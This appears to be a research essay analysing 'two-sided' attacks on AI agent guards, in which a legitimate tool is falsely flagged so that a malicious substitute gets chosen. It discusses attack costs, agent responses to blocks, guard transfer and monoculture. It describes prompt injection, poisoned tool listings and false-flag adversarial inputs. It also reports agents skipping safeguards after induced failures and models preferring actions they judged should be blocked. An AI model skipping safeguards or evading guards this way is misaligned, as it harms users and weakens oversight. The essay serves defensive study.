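Retrying is cheap and already common. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub and found that attackers often upload many at a time and republish the same skill under new names or accounts. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had commercial coding models write malicious tools, and a separate program ran each one to check that it worked. Each working tool cost an average of 1.3 to 3.3 cents. Marketplaces also publish their scan results, so an attacker can see which versions failed.

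Suppose a guard lets through only 16% of an attacker's versions, as Lakera Guard did with the reviews that contained commands. If the attacker publishes ten versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. This figure is only illustrative. Versions by the same author tend to resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, and a registry might ban the account after the first few failures.

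Retrying helps the attacker less with the target than with the substitute, because each live attempt adds text or reports to something the attacker doesn't own. The difference is smaller if anyone can download the guard, since the attacker can then practice both getting the target flagged and getting the substitute past the guard in private.

A defender is more likely to find a two-sided attack by examining the flag on the target than the pass given to the substitute. If the system keeps logs, the flag leaves an entry, and the target's makers have a reason to complain when they notice it. The substitute's pass looks like any other pass. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%, so an operator who reviewed passes at random would look at hundreds of ordinary skills for each malicious one.

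A flag on a legitimate option is not a clear sign of an attack, though, where false alarms are common. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) compared scanners on two skill marketplaces and found that they flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. On one marketplace, at least one scanner flagged 16% of the skills with more than 1,000 installations. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one of five scanners, 72% were flagged by only one. A new flag on a popular skill would therefore hardly stand out. A change in a product's results is probably more informative, for example when it starts to fail although its makers haven't altered it.

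### Where the advantage shrinks

Registries that review code make harm harder to hide. Shi and colleagues built a checker that compares tools' descriptions with their code. In a labelled sample of real MCP tools, it found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of the mismatches it reported were real. A check like that should catch a converter that claims to work locally but uploads files. It would also reject many honest tools with careless descriptions, possibly including the target.

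Existing scanners are less reliable. Hu and colleagues hid malicious functions in 5,727 real tools and ran six detectors on them. Cisco's MCP Scanner missed only 20% of the tools that sent local files to an outside server, and it flagged at most 1.9% of harmless code repositories in any category. But it missed at least 90% of the tools for several other kinds of harm. When the researchers counted a flag from any of the six detectors, they missed only 0.5% to 21.5% of the tools, depending on the harm, but flagged 51% to 82% of harmless repositories, depending on the category. A registry that combined the detectors this way would stop most malicious substitutes, but it would often flag the legitimate target even if the attacker did nothing to it.

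Reputation matters to an established company because it can't abandon its name after a failed version, and customers may leave its other products if someone finds hidden harm in one. Reputation gives little protection against new accounts unless the registry or the agent insists on a track record, which would be hard on honest newcomers. Holzbauer and colleagues examined a sample of flagged skills and found that 43% of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's mark of popularity. On such measures, the repositories looked much like a random sample. A company selling a lawful but worse product risks even less, since it has nothing illegal to hide.

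The advantage disappears if the attacker can edit the target. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could have taken over. With that access, an attacker could easily get the target flagged but would have little reason to, because they could use the target itself to do harm, without a substitute. Liu and colleagues found that poisoned descriptions worked in 95.2% of cases when they altered an existing, trusted tool, compared with 82.8% for a new one. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) also found that attacks succeeded more often when they poisoned an agent's most frequently used tools.

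The most serious exception is an attacker who can post where people compare the options. Zendel and colleagues planted reviews that falsely reported a safety hazard at rival travel businesses and recommended the attacker's own listing. These made up a quarter of the reviews on each page. The agents chose the attacker's listing in 60.4% of queries, up from 0.7% without the planted reviews. ProtectAI's classifier passed all of the planted reviews, and Lakera Guard passed 78% of them, not far below its 92% pass rate for genuine reviews.

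The agent itself rules out the rivals and no guard flags the target, so this isn't a two-sided attack in the sense used here. But a single review both discredits the target and promotes the substitute, so the two take the attacker equal effort. The results again varied widely by model, from 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

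## What an agent does after an option is flagged

Flagging the legitimate option helps the attacker only if the agent then chooses the substitute. No published experiment appears to test which option an agent chooses after one of several is falsely flagged. The evidence in this section comes from agents that encountered correct denials, failed services or warnings, so it bears only indirectly on whether an agent would choose the substitute.

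An agent can react to a flag on the target in five ways, shown here with the file converter.

| Reaction | Example | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent reports that it couldn't convert the files | The target loses a user and the substitute gains nothing |
| Retry | The agent requests the same package again | None, unless the guard's verdict varies and the target now passes |
| Ask a person | The agent asks the user whether to install the package anyway | Depends on the answer |
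| Repair the action | The agent requests the same package with safer settings | The attack fails if the new request passes |
| Switch | The agent installs another package | The attack succeeds if that package is the substitute |

The attack is complete only when the agent switches to the substitute. Other reactions may delay the switch without preventing it, since an agent can retry twice, ask the user and then switch.

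### What the flag adds to the substitute's chances

Suppose that with all three converters available, the agent picks the target with probability 0.60, the third option with 0.25 and the substitute with 0.15. Suppose also that when a flag blocks an option, the remaining options split its probability in proportion to their own. These probabilities are invented, like the scores in the earlier example.

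| What the attacker achieves | Target | Third option | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.706 | 0.294 | 0 |
| Flag on the target only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass for the substitute only | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Both halves | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Getting the target flagged doesn't help the attacker unless the substitute also passes the guard, because otherwise the guard removes the substitute. If both happen, the substitute's chance of being chosen is 0.15 / (0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375, which is 2.5 times its chance if it passes but the target isn't flagged. In general, if the target's weight is w, flagging it multiplies the substitute's chance by 1 / (1 − w), so an attacker gains most from flagging a dominant product. If the target's weight were only 0.20, the multiplier would be 1.25, and flagging it might not be worth the effort.

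The honest third option limits the substitute's gain because it takes most of the target's 0.60 chance of being chosen: 0.375 goes to the third option and 0.225 to the substitute. Without the third option, the agent would have to choose the substitute or give up. If the list included another honest converter with the same weight as the third option, the substitute's chance with both halves of the attack in place would drop to 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23.

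Proportional sharing is a convenient assumption, and the substitute's real share could be higher or lower. A substitute that imitates the target's name and features would probably gain more than a proportional share. If it took 80% of the target's weight, its chance of being chosen would rise to 0.63. But an agent that always picks the best remaining option would choose the third converter and never the substitute. Flagging the target would help the attacker against such an agent only if the substitute had first been made the runner-up.

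The place of the guard matters too. If it screens listings before the agent reads them, the agent never sees the target and simply chooses from what is left. It has nothing to react to. If the guard checks the request to install, the agent first picks the target, receives a denial and then reacts. Let q be the probability that it switches after that denial. The substitute's chance is then

0.15 + 0.60 × q × 0.375 = 0.15 + 0.225q.

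This gives 0.375 if the agent always switches, about 0.26 if it switches half the time, and 0.15 if it always stops. The attacker therefore gets the full benefit of the flag when the guard is on the listings, but when the guard is on actions, the benefit shrinks the more often the agent stops instead of switching.

### After a blocked action

In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs and blocks those it classifies as risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a block redirects Claude to a different approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed on its own or asks the user.

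That suggests a fairly high q, but neither statement includes a number, and an agent can change its approach and still use the same package. Denials are common enough to matter. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. The figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. This limit should stop an agent that keeps looking for a way around the classifier. It would do little against a two-sided attack, which may produce only one block before the agent tries the substitute and the classifier allows it.

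A person's approval is not a strong safeguard either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. A user who sees a warning on one converter but not another may also tell the agent to use the one without the warning.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of retries. Its guard checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs, and denies any call that the rules don't permit. It uses no score or threshold. The researchers tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. In one version, the agent was told only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken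 and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

| Result | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked calls per denied action | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Task success | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents often repeated a call that had just failed, especially when they didn't know why it failed. Feedback reduced these repeats and helped agents meet the missing requirement more often. Its effect on task success could be due to chance. Without any guard, the task success rate was 72.7%.

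Sankar and colleagues found that more than nine in ten denied actions never went through, even with feedback. They didn't count how many of these ended in a switch to another option, so their results don't give a value for q. A false flag would probably leave the agent with even fewer ways to recover. An agent can ask a customer to confirm an exchange, but it has no missing step to complete when a guard wrongly calls a sound package malicious.

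In another of their tests, a guard blocked legitimate work and left no permitted alternative. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, they let agents read records but not change them, which also blocked harmless changes that users had requested. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where those tasks rarely needed changes, success stayed at about 75%. An agent choosing among many similar packages does have an alternative when one is blocked, and the two-sided attacker needs it to have one.

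### Feedback and repair

Some guards suggest or compute a way for the agent to continue after a flag. This is useful when the flag is correct, but when it is false, it may lead the agent to the substitute.

Sankar and colleagues also built an automatic repair for calls denied because of one of their arguments (the values the agent fills in). The repair program searches for a similar call that keeps the user's intent, and it proves that the rules allow that call. It found one for 88 of 252 such denials, in a median of 2 milliseconds. They tested it only on recorded denials, so no agent received a repair during a task.

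Most of these repairs exchanged one option for another. In 64 cases the search sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. A package name is also an argument, and if the repair software could change it freely, it might switch from the target to any package the guard passed, including the substitute. LeanGuard's search relies on a definition of which edits preserve the user's intent, so the risk of a switch would depend on whether that definition lets the package change.

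In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), the agent has to find its own fix when a guard blocks an action. The paper tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45 ordinary computer tasks, each with an added hazard, such as unrelated browsing history that the agent should not delete. A guard built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked every action. When it blocked one, it returned a short explanation, and the agent could propose a revised action. The run ended after two unsuccessful retries.

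The guard changed little. The agent completed 62.2% of tasks safely with or without it, while unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%. The remaining 4.4% of guarded runs were two that ended at the retry limit. Without the guard, one of these had been unsafe and the other had succeeded. The guard may have blocked the second one by mistake, and that run ended without the agent switching to another option. This is only one run, however, and the test software set the retry limit that ended it.

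*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tri-Guard, a guard trained to return "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An update gives the agent an explanation of what is wrong with its plan and a request to revise it while keeping the user's goal. The guard then checks the new plan, up to a limit of three attempts. Of 1,885 updates in the paper's tests, 93.4% led to a decision to proceed or refuse after one more revision, and 2.5% reached the limit.

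The results below compare Tri-Guard with the same model before the extra training. Each is an average over four agents that encountered malicious instructions in their tools' output.

| Guard | Attack success | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.95% | 41.53% | 3.59% |
| Untrained model | 5.40% | 26.53% | 53.20% |
| Tri-Guard | 7.80% | 72.68% | 16.09% |

Much of the difference in refusals follows from the design, because a "refuse" decision tells the agent to stop. The guard's response can largely determine whether the agent gives up or carries on. Tri-Guard gives users a much better result, but slightly more attacks succeed. If its flag were false, the agent's tendency to carry on would raise q.

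The wording of the feedback could matter even more. Sun and colleagues quote a hint from another system, ToolSafe: "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls." An agent that receives this after the legitimate option is falsely flagged has practically been told to switch. Naming the suspected problem and asking the agent to check it would give the legitimate option a better chance, although nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on false flags.

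### Persistence when a safeguard fails

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a different attack that also relies on the agent persisting with its task. Each task in the study required a safeguard before a sensitive step: a backup before changing a file, a scan before uploading one, or an access check before querying a database. The attacker makes the safeguard's service fail temporarily, for instance by using up a quota that several applications share. The attacker can't change the agent's instructions or tools, and the agent decides what to do next.

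The researchers induced service failures that deprived the agents of a safeguard. In a two-sided attack, a false flag instead deprives them of a legitimate option. The agents in the study also had no malicious product to choose. The study is therefore evidence that agents work around obstacles, but it doesn't measure how often they would pick the substitute.

The main experiment covered seven models and twelve kinds of task, with 756 runs in all. The table counts the runs that ended normally.

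| Condition | Any loss of protection | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 84 of 251 (33.5%) | None possible |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 9 of 247 (3.6%) |
| Faults aimed at the safeguard | 49.4% | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |

The gap between 9 and 41 is partly due to the targeted faults affecting more runs. The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 cases where protection was lost after a fault, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed the loss.

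The first row shows that many agents skipped the safeguard even when it was working, so not every unprotected action can be blamed on the attack. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 targeted runs it had ignored the safeguard from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 targeted runs. For Qwen Plus, targeted faults raised the overall rate of protection loss by 58.3 percentage points.

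A further 1,296 runs with four models tested whether clearer or repeated failure messages would make agents more careful. Repetition made DeepSeek V4 Pro less careful: it lost protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it failed three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Across the models, the message's description of the safeguard made little difference. Protection was lost in 43 of 143 runs when the message described the safeguard as failed, 44 of 143 when it said incomplete, and 48 of 142 when it said unknown.

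In some runs, the agent could also use a tool to verify a signed record of the safeguard's status. This helped DeepSeek Flash, whose losses fell from six to none when the status was unknown, but it didn't help GPT-4o mini. In 68 runs, agents planned unprotected operations after the tool had returned authentic evidence that the protection was missing. Every loss after a fault followed a new response from the model, so the agents weren't just finishing steps they had already scheduled.

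Ma and colleagues then built a defence called ARGUS, which takes the decision to skip a safeguard away from the agent. It works in three steps:

1. It keeps a list of the conditions that must hold before each sensitive effect, with evidence tied to the particular file, destination or database. A scan of an earlier version of a file doesn't count for the current one.
2. It can test the agent's alternative plan on an isolated copy and reject it if a condition is missing at any step. For a file change, a plan that makes the backup afterwards fails, even if it uses the same tools.
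3. It checks the conditions again immediately before the real action, whichever tool the agent uses.

In a separate test with four models and 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred without the defence. None occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with enforcement. The researchers acknowledge that a gate the agent can't bypass should achieve this, so the effect on completed work is more informative. With the safeguard failing, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 when it also gave guidance on permitted alternatives. This improvement is less certain than it looks, because its confidence interval reaches zero. With the same guidance added, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

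ARGUS wouldn't necessarily stop a two-sided attack. If the required condition is a pass from the guard, a substitute that the guard wrongly passes will meet it. ARGUS would be more useful if it also enforced a rule that didn't depend on the guard's result, such as a ban on sending the user's files to an unapproved server. That rule would apply whichever converter the agent chose, provided the package's network traffic went through ARGUS, which doesn't cover tools outside its control.

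### When the flag is only a warning

An advisory flag leaves the target on the list, so its effect depends on how much the warning lowers the agent's preference. Suppose that a warning multiplies an option's weight by d, where 0 has the same effect as a block and 1 means that the agent ignores the warning. If the attacker achieves both halves, the substitute's chance is

0.15 / (0.60d + 0.25 + 0.15).

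With d = 0.5, that is about 0.21, compared with 0.375 under a blocking flag. But a weak warning also protects the agent less when the guard correctly flags the substitute.

| What the attacker achieves | Substitute's chance, blocking flags | Substitute's chance, warnings that halve the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 | 0.08 |
| Flag on the target only | 0 | 0.12 |
| Pass for the substitute only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
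| Both halves | 0.375 | 0.21 |

When flags are advisory, the attacker gains less from a complete success but can benefit from a partial one. A false flag on the target raises the substitute's chance of being chosen from 0.08 to 0.12, even when the guard also flags the substitute.

The value of d for real agents is uncertain. Sun and colleagues found that existing guards detected 58.57% of prompt-injection attacks on average. Even when a guard detected the risk, less than 37.26% of the attacks were blocked, and the agent completed the user's original task in less than 2.31% of cases. Many attacks still succeeded when the guards' output was fed back to the agent. These agents were reading instructions written to mislead them, which may have weakened the warning's effect. An agent that reads an honest listing with a false warning might give the warning more weight.

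Warnings may fail because a model can recognise a bad action and still prefer it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested search agents in the previous section, tested this in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They gave three open models scenarios in which an action was possible but broke a stated policy. The model either judged the action as "allow" or "block", or chose between it and other tool calls. They measured that choice by the probability the model gave to each action, and the model did not carry any of them out.

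| Model | Cases judged "block" in which the model still preferred the action |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 60 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 35 of 60 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 60 of 60 |

The models still had some of the relevant information when they chose. A simple classifier learned to tell safe cases from unsafe ones using a model's internal state while the model judged an action. The classifier could still partly tell them apart using the internal state while the model was choosing. Its best scores ranged from 0.756 to 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

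The team then altered the models' internal states. Changes that pushed the judgment strongly towards "block" affected the choice only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as changes designed to influence the choice. The result was similar when the judgment and the choice were part of the same text. The models seem to use partly separate mechanisms to judge an action and to choose it, at least in these scenarios.

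But when the researchers added an outside "block" verdict to the prompt, it strongly shifted the preferences of all three models. An advisory flag is also an outside verdict, so an agent might act on a guard's false warning about the target while ignoring its own correct suspicion of the substitute, which is the worst combination for the user. The experiment didn't test this, and its flagged actions really did break the policy. A false hazard claim in a review can also turn an agent away from a competitor, but an official-looking flag might carry more authority.

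Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues don't necessarily contradict each other, because a warning can shift an agent's preference considerably without reversing it. That shift may be enough for a two-sided attacker if the agent already rated the target and the substitute similarly, but an advisory flag will probably achieve little if the agent strongly prefers the target.

### When options vanish without a flag

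An attacker can also keep legitimate options from reaching the agent without using the guard. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) attacks the search step that selects a few tools from a large catalogue. The attacker publishes many tools whose descriptions match likely user requests. If these tools fill the shortlist, the agent never sees a legitimate one.

One test covered ten kinds of task on ToolBench, a catalogue of 11,759 tools, with a shortlist of five. When an attacker added an average of 145 tools, about 1.2% of the catalogue, those tools filled all five places for 91% of the test requests. The three models in that test chose one of the attacker's tools 94.6% to 96.1% of the time.

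An attacker who fills the shortlist with their own tools removes the honest third option along with the target, so the agent can only choose one of those tools or decline to use any. In the converter example, by contrast, an attacker who gets the target flagged and a substitute past the guard still loses to the third option more often than not. Filling the shortlist also doesn't require a false positive, so the target's makers won't find a flag to complain about.

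The attacker's tools still have to pass any guard that checks them. In the experiment, their descriptions contained no instructions to the agent, and filtering them with Meta's Llama Prompt Guard made no difference to the attack's success. The tools also did nothing harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether a guard that examined code or behaviour would catch malicious tools.

The attacker has to publish and maintain many tools, which is realistic in open catalogues but much harder where someone vets the publishers. When Jawad and Brunel allowed each publisher at most two of the five places on the shortlist, the attacker could no longer fill it from one account. The agent still chose one of the attacker's tools 41.4% of the time, down from 84.8% in the same test without the limit. An attacker with several accounts could get around the limit.

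## How sharing one guard model helps the attacker

An attacker has to prepare a false flag or a pass for a particular guard. With fewer guards to study, the preparation costs less and reaches more agents. Guards can be shared in three ways, which often occur together:

- One guard judges both the target and the substitute.
- Many deployments use the same guard.
- The attacker has a copy of the guard because its developer published the weights (the model's parameters).

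| Kind of sharing | What it saves in getting the target flagged | What it saves in getting the substitute passed |
|---|---|---|
| One guard for both candidates | The attacker has only one guard to identify and study | The same study shows what to keep out of the substitute's listing |
| Many deployments, one guard | One altered review or picture can cause flags in all of them | One version of the substitute can pass in all of them |
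| The attacker holds a copy | Failed attempts stay private | The attacker can test every version before publishing any |

No experiment appears to have measured these savings.

Suppose an attacker has to guess which guard is in use and guesses correctly half the time. If one guard judges both candidates, the attack can succeed at most 50% of the time. If a marketplace's scanner judges the substitute and the agent's own guard judges the target, the attacker has to guess both guards correctly, which lowers the limit to 25% if the guesses are independent.

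Using one guard for both candidates also restricts the attacker, because corrupted training data that makes the guard stricter in general will make it more likely to flag the substitute too.

When many deployments share a guard, the attacker doesn't need to know which agent a customer uses. But a false flag that appears everywhere also produces more complaints, and the guard's developer can correct it for everyone with one update.

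The attack tested by Zhang and colleagues succeeded against Llama Guard 3 92% of the time with access to the model's parameters and 74% with queries alone, averaged over three positions for the added text. A copy of the guard is therefore useful but not essential if the attacker can query the guard freely. A real operator might notice or limit those queries, though.

### How well false flags transfer

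If deployments use different guards, the number of deployments an attacker can affect depends on transfer, the degree to which an input made to mislead one guard also misleads another. Zhang and colleagues tested text they had prepared for Llama Guard 3 on four other models.

| Model | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the guard attacked) | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 54.8% |
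| Llama Guard (original) | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% |

They conclude that attacks transfer better between models with similar architectures or training data, and note that Llama Guard 2 and 3 both derive from Llama 3 models. That makes sense because models built from the same base inherit much of how it represents text, so a string that one mistakes for unsafe content may mislead the other too.

Vicuna fits this explanation less well. Vicuna and the original Llama Guard's base model both come from the older Llama 2 generation, yet the text worked twice as often on Vicuna as on Llama Guard. Part of the reason may be that Vicuna is easier to fool. When the researchers prepared text for each model separately and inserted it at random positions, it worked on 94.3% of prompts for Vicuna, 79.6% for Llama Guard 2 and 53.5% for the original Llama Guard. If only ease of fooling mattered, Vicuna should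 have come ahead of Llama Guard 2 in the transfer test. It didn't, which is some evidence that shared ancestry matters, but one source model and four others are too few to separate the two causes.

Some of the transfer may also come from toxic words. The attacker could use them in the setting that produced the text, and many guards probably react to them whether or not the guards are related.

The GPT-4o result matters most for a rival who can't query the victim's guard. Even with queries to GPT-4o, the attack succeeded at most 15.5% of the time, and developing it on an open guard instead was almost useless.

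Altered photographs transferred even less well. Shi and colleagues made photographs for each of four guards and tried them on the other three. The photographs succeeded 75.6–85.9% of the time on the guard they were made for, but only 0.7–3.7% of the time on the others. Those made for Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, worked 0.9% of the time on LLaVA-Guard and 3.7% on Qwen-Guard.

They attribute this to the guards' different vision encoders. An encoder turns a picture into numbers that the rest of the guard uses, and the attack makes those numbers resemble the ones that unsafe pictures produce. A different encoder turns the same pixels into different numbers, so the resemblance is lost. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. If it is right, two guards with different names and training could still share this weakness if they use the same encoder. An operator who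 wants guards that fail differently would then have to check their components as well as their developers.

To see how transfer affects how many agents an attacker can reach, suppose that 1,000 agents screen the target's listing and that these success rates apply to listings. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

| Prepared input | False flags if all agents use the guard attacked | False flags if agents are split evenly among the guards |
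|---|---|---|
| Text, with Llama Guard 3, 2 and 1 and GPT-4o | 988 | 483 |
| Pictures, with the four image guards | 756–859 | 194–243 |

Using several guards reduces the damage in both cases, but much less when some guards are related. These figures apply to inputs prepared for one guard, and an attacker who prepared for several at once might do better.

Low transfer can help the attacker. The competitor in the scenario that Shi and colleagues describe would not want the same pictures to trigger its own guard. A two-sided attacker selling a substitute usually wants the target flagged for as many customers as possible, so high transfer is better. But if the attacker wants to win the customers of one particular service, a flag that appears only there is harder to notice, because the target's makers might test their product on another guard and find nothing wrong.

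Both studies measured induced false positives, so they don't show how often a substitute that passes one guard also passes others. A substitute whose harm is in its code will probably pass any guard that reads only the listing. Using a variety of guards would therefore make it harder to get the legitimate option flagged, but would hardly affect whether such a substitute passes. If the harm is visible in the listing's text, wording that fools one guard may not fool another.

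### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on one model. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy the harvest if everyone plants the same crop, and computer security researchers often use the same analogy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without an attack or other shock.

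In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own ranking. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the firm that hires second takes the runner-up. The paper proves that both firms can have good reason to use the algorithm even though both would hire better people, on average, if neither did. The argument has three steps:

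1. Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as a private ranking. If a private ranking and the algorithm agree on the best applicant, the second firm gets a runner-up either way. If they disagree, a private ranking gives it a first choice instead. The model assumes that this first choice is better on average, so the second firm prefers its own ranking.
2. Now make the algorithm more accurate, until a firm whose competitor uses it does equally well with either ranking.
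3. At that point, a firm that ranks privately would do better if its competitor did too, because a less accurate competitor leaves better applicants behind. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but the joint result is still worse.

The loss in this model comes from competition for the same applicants. Agents don't compete like this, since any number of them can install the same converter. But operators choosing a guard have a similar incentive. Each gains from picking the most accurate guard and has little reason to consider that every new user makes that guard a more attractive target. Sharing would therefore be common even if every operator understood the risk.

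Different models can also fail on the same inputs. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measured how often separate systems reject the same people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) write in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that those results support the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that such shared rejections are more common when systems use the same pretrained model or training data. The transfer from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 2 fits this hypothesis, although Bommasani and colleagues studied ordinary errors, not attacks.

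Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. If k models learn from separate datasets and each gets an input wrong with probability q, they all get it wrong with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.1 and three models, that is 0.001.

With a single dataset, training several models with different random choices helps against errors caused by those choices, but not necessarily against other errors. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a joint error then shrinks exponentially with the number of models, provided the training method is replicable, meaning that it usually produces the same model from different samples if the random choices stay the same.

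Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data doesn't fix those. Suppose one honest package in 1,000 explains how to override system settings, and a guard can learn that such packages are harmless only if its training data includes at least one. A random sample of 1,000 packages has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it contains none, all guards trained on it may flag such packages. Reducing the chance of this gap to 1% would take a sample of about 4,600 packages.

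These results assume random samples rather than inputs chosen by an attacker. The goal for individual inputs also applies only to those that a single model gets right more often than not. If a training method produces a model with an error rate of at most 1% in 99% of cases, at least 96% of inputs qualify. Ordinary users rarely encounter the rest, but an attacker would search for them.

### The case for a shared model

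Raghavan later co-wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which concludes, based mainly on hiring, that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose.

The best-known objection to firms all using the same algorithm is that an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by every firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. Once the top applicant takes a job, the next firm hires the runner-up.

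They accept that this reply fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because the number of jobs is then not fixed. A guard works the same way, since it can pass every package or none. If a shared guard falsely flags a converter, the converter is therefore blocked wherever operators have set that guard to block what it flags. If the operators used different guards, the converter would probably still pass some of them.

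The agent's choice is more like hiring, since an agent usually needs only one converter. A false flag may not reduce the number of converters that agents install, but it can change which ones they install. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that monoculture will probably exclude different people from jobs even if it excludes the same number. That may be tolerable when the errors are accidental, but when an attacker chooses whom to exclude, the target is harmed even if the total stays the same.

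They come closest to discussing an adversary when they consider gaming, which means raising one's own score without becoming any better. A single algorithm gives everyone the same test to game. But applicants can also game one firm's test when firms use different algorithms, and a shared algorithm that averages many scores may discourage gaming more than either arrangement. This argument covers only half of a two-sided attack, because the attacker also worsens a rival's score.

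Averaging is the strongest part of their defence. They simulated a pool of 1,000 applicants whose quality the firms could estimate only roughly. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of many independent estimates, because independent errors tend to cancel out. The firms did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse still when all of them used the same single estimate.

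Errors caused by an attacker don't cancel in the same way, but averaging can still help if inputs that fool one guard rarely fool the others. If four guards give scores between 0 and 1, an input that fools only one of them can change the average by at most 0.25. The converter in the running example is flagged only if its score rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so fooling one guard would not be enough. If the input also fools related guards, the average could rise enough.

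Hedden and Raghavan also point out that real algorithms often make correlated errors because they learn from overlapping data. They use this to argue that a variety of algorithms offers less than its supporters claim, but correlated errors weaken their own case for averaging too.

They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every result comes from one algorithm. This argument remains strong when there is an adversary, and the same should be true of false flags. How much this helps depends on how quickly the developer learns of the problem and how quickly operators install the correction. If the guard's weights are public, the attacker can download the corrected version and try again.

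Their defence therefore seems reasonable for accidental errors in markets like hiring, but much weaker for a single guard that anyone can download and attack. A shared system that combines unrelated guards would be easier to defend.

### Whether several guards count as independent

An operator who adds a second guard may assume that the two make unrelated mistakes. If each lets through 20% of attacks, the pair would then let through only 4%. In general, if the guards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs and their failures have correlation ρ, the share that passes both is

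p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With a correlation of 0.6, the pair would let through 13.6%, more than three times as much as the operator expected.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested how far safeguards fail together. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, including a guard model, a filter for unlikely text and two classifiers that read Vicuna's internal state. They used 100 harmful requests to try to make Vicuna produce forbidden answers. They distinguished three measures of diversity that are easy to confuse.

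| What they measured | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards | They prepared a separate attack for each safeguard |
| Whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt | They gave both safeguards identical prompts |
| What gets past all the safeguards together | They attacked the assembled system |

The formula above applies only when both safeguards receive the same prompts. Testing each safeguard with separate attacks can reveal that both have trouble with the same requests, but each may still catch the wording that gets past the other.

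Some requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured a baseline for the separate attacks. They ran the same attack several times with no safeguard and found an average correlation of 0.620 between runs. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. The highest exceeded it by 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. Among pairs without the guard model, differences in how easily Vicuna answered each request accounted for 71% of the correlation.

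The safeguards' failures were clearly related, but the experiment couldn't attribute the relationship to anything that particular pairs had in common. A raw correlation between two guards could therefore mislead an operator, because it may reflect how difficult the test items are rather than something the guards share.

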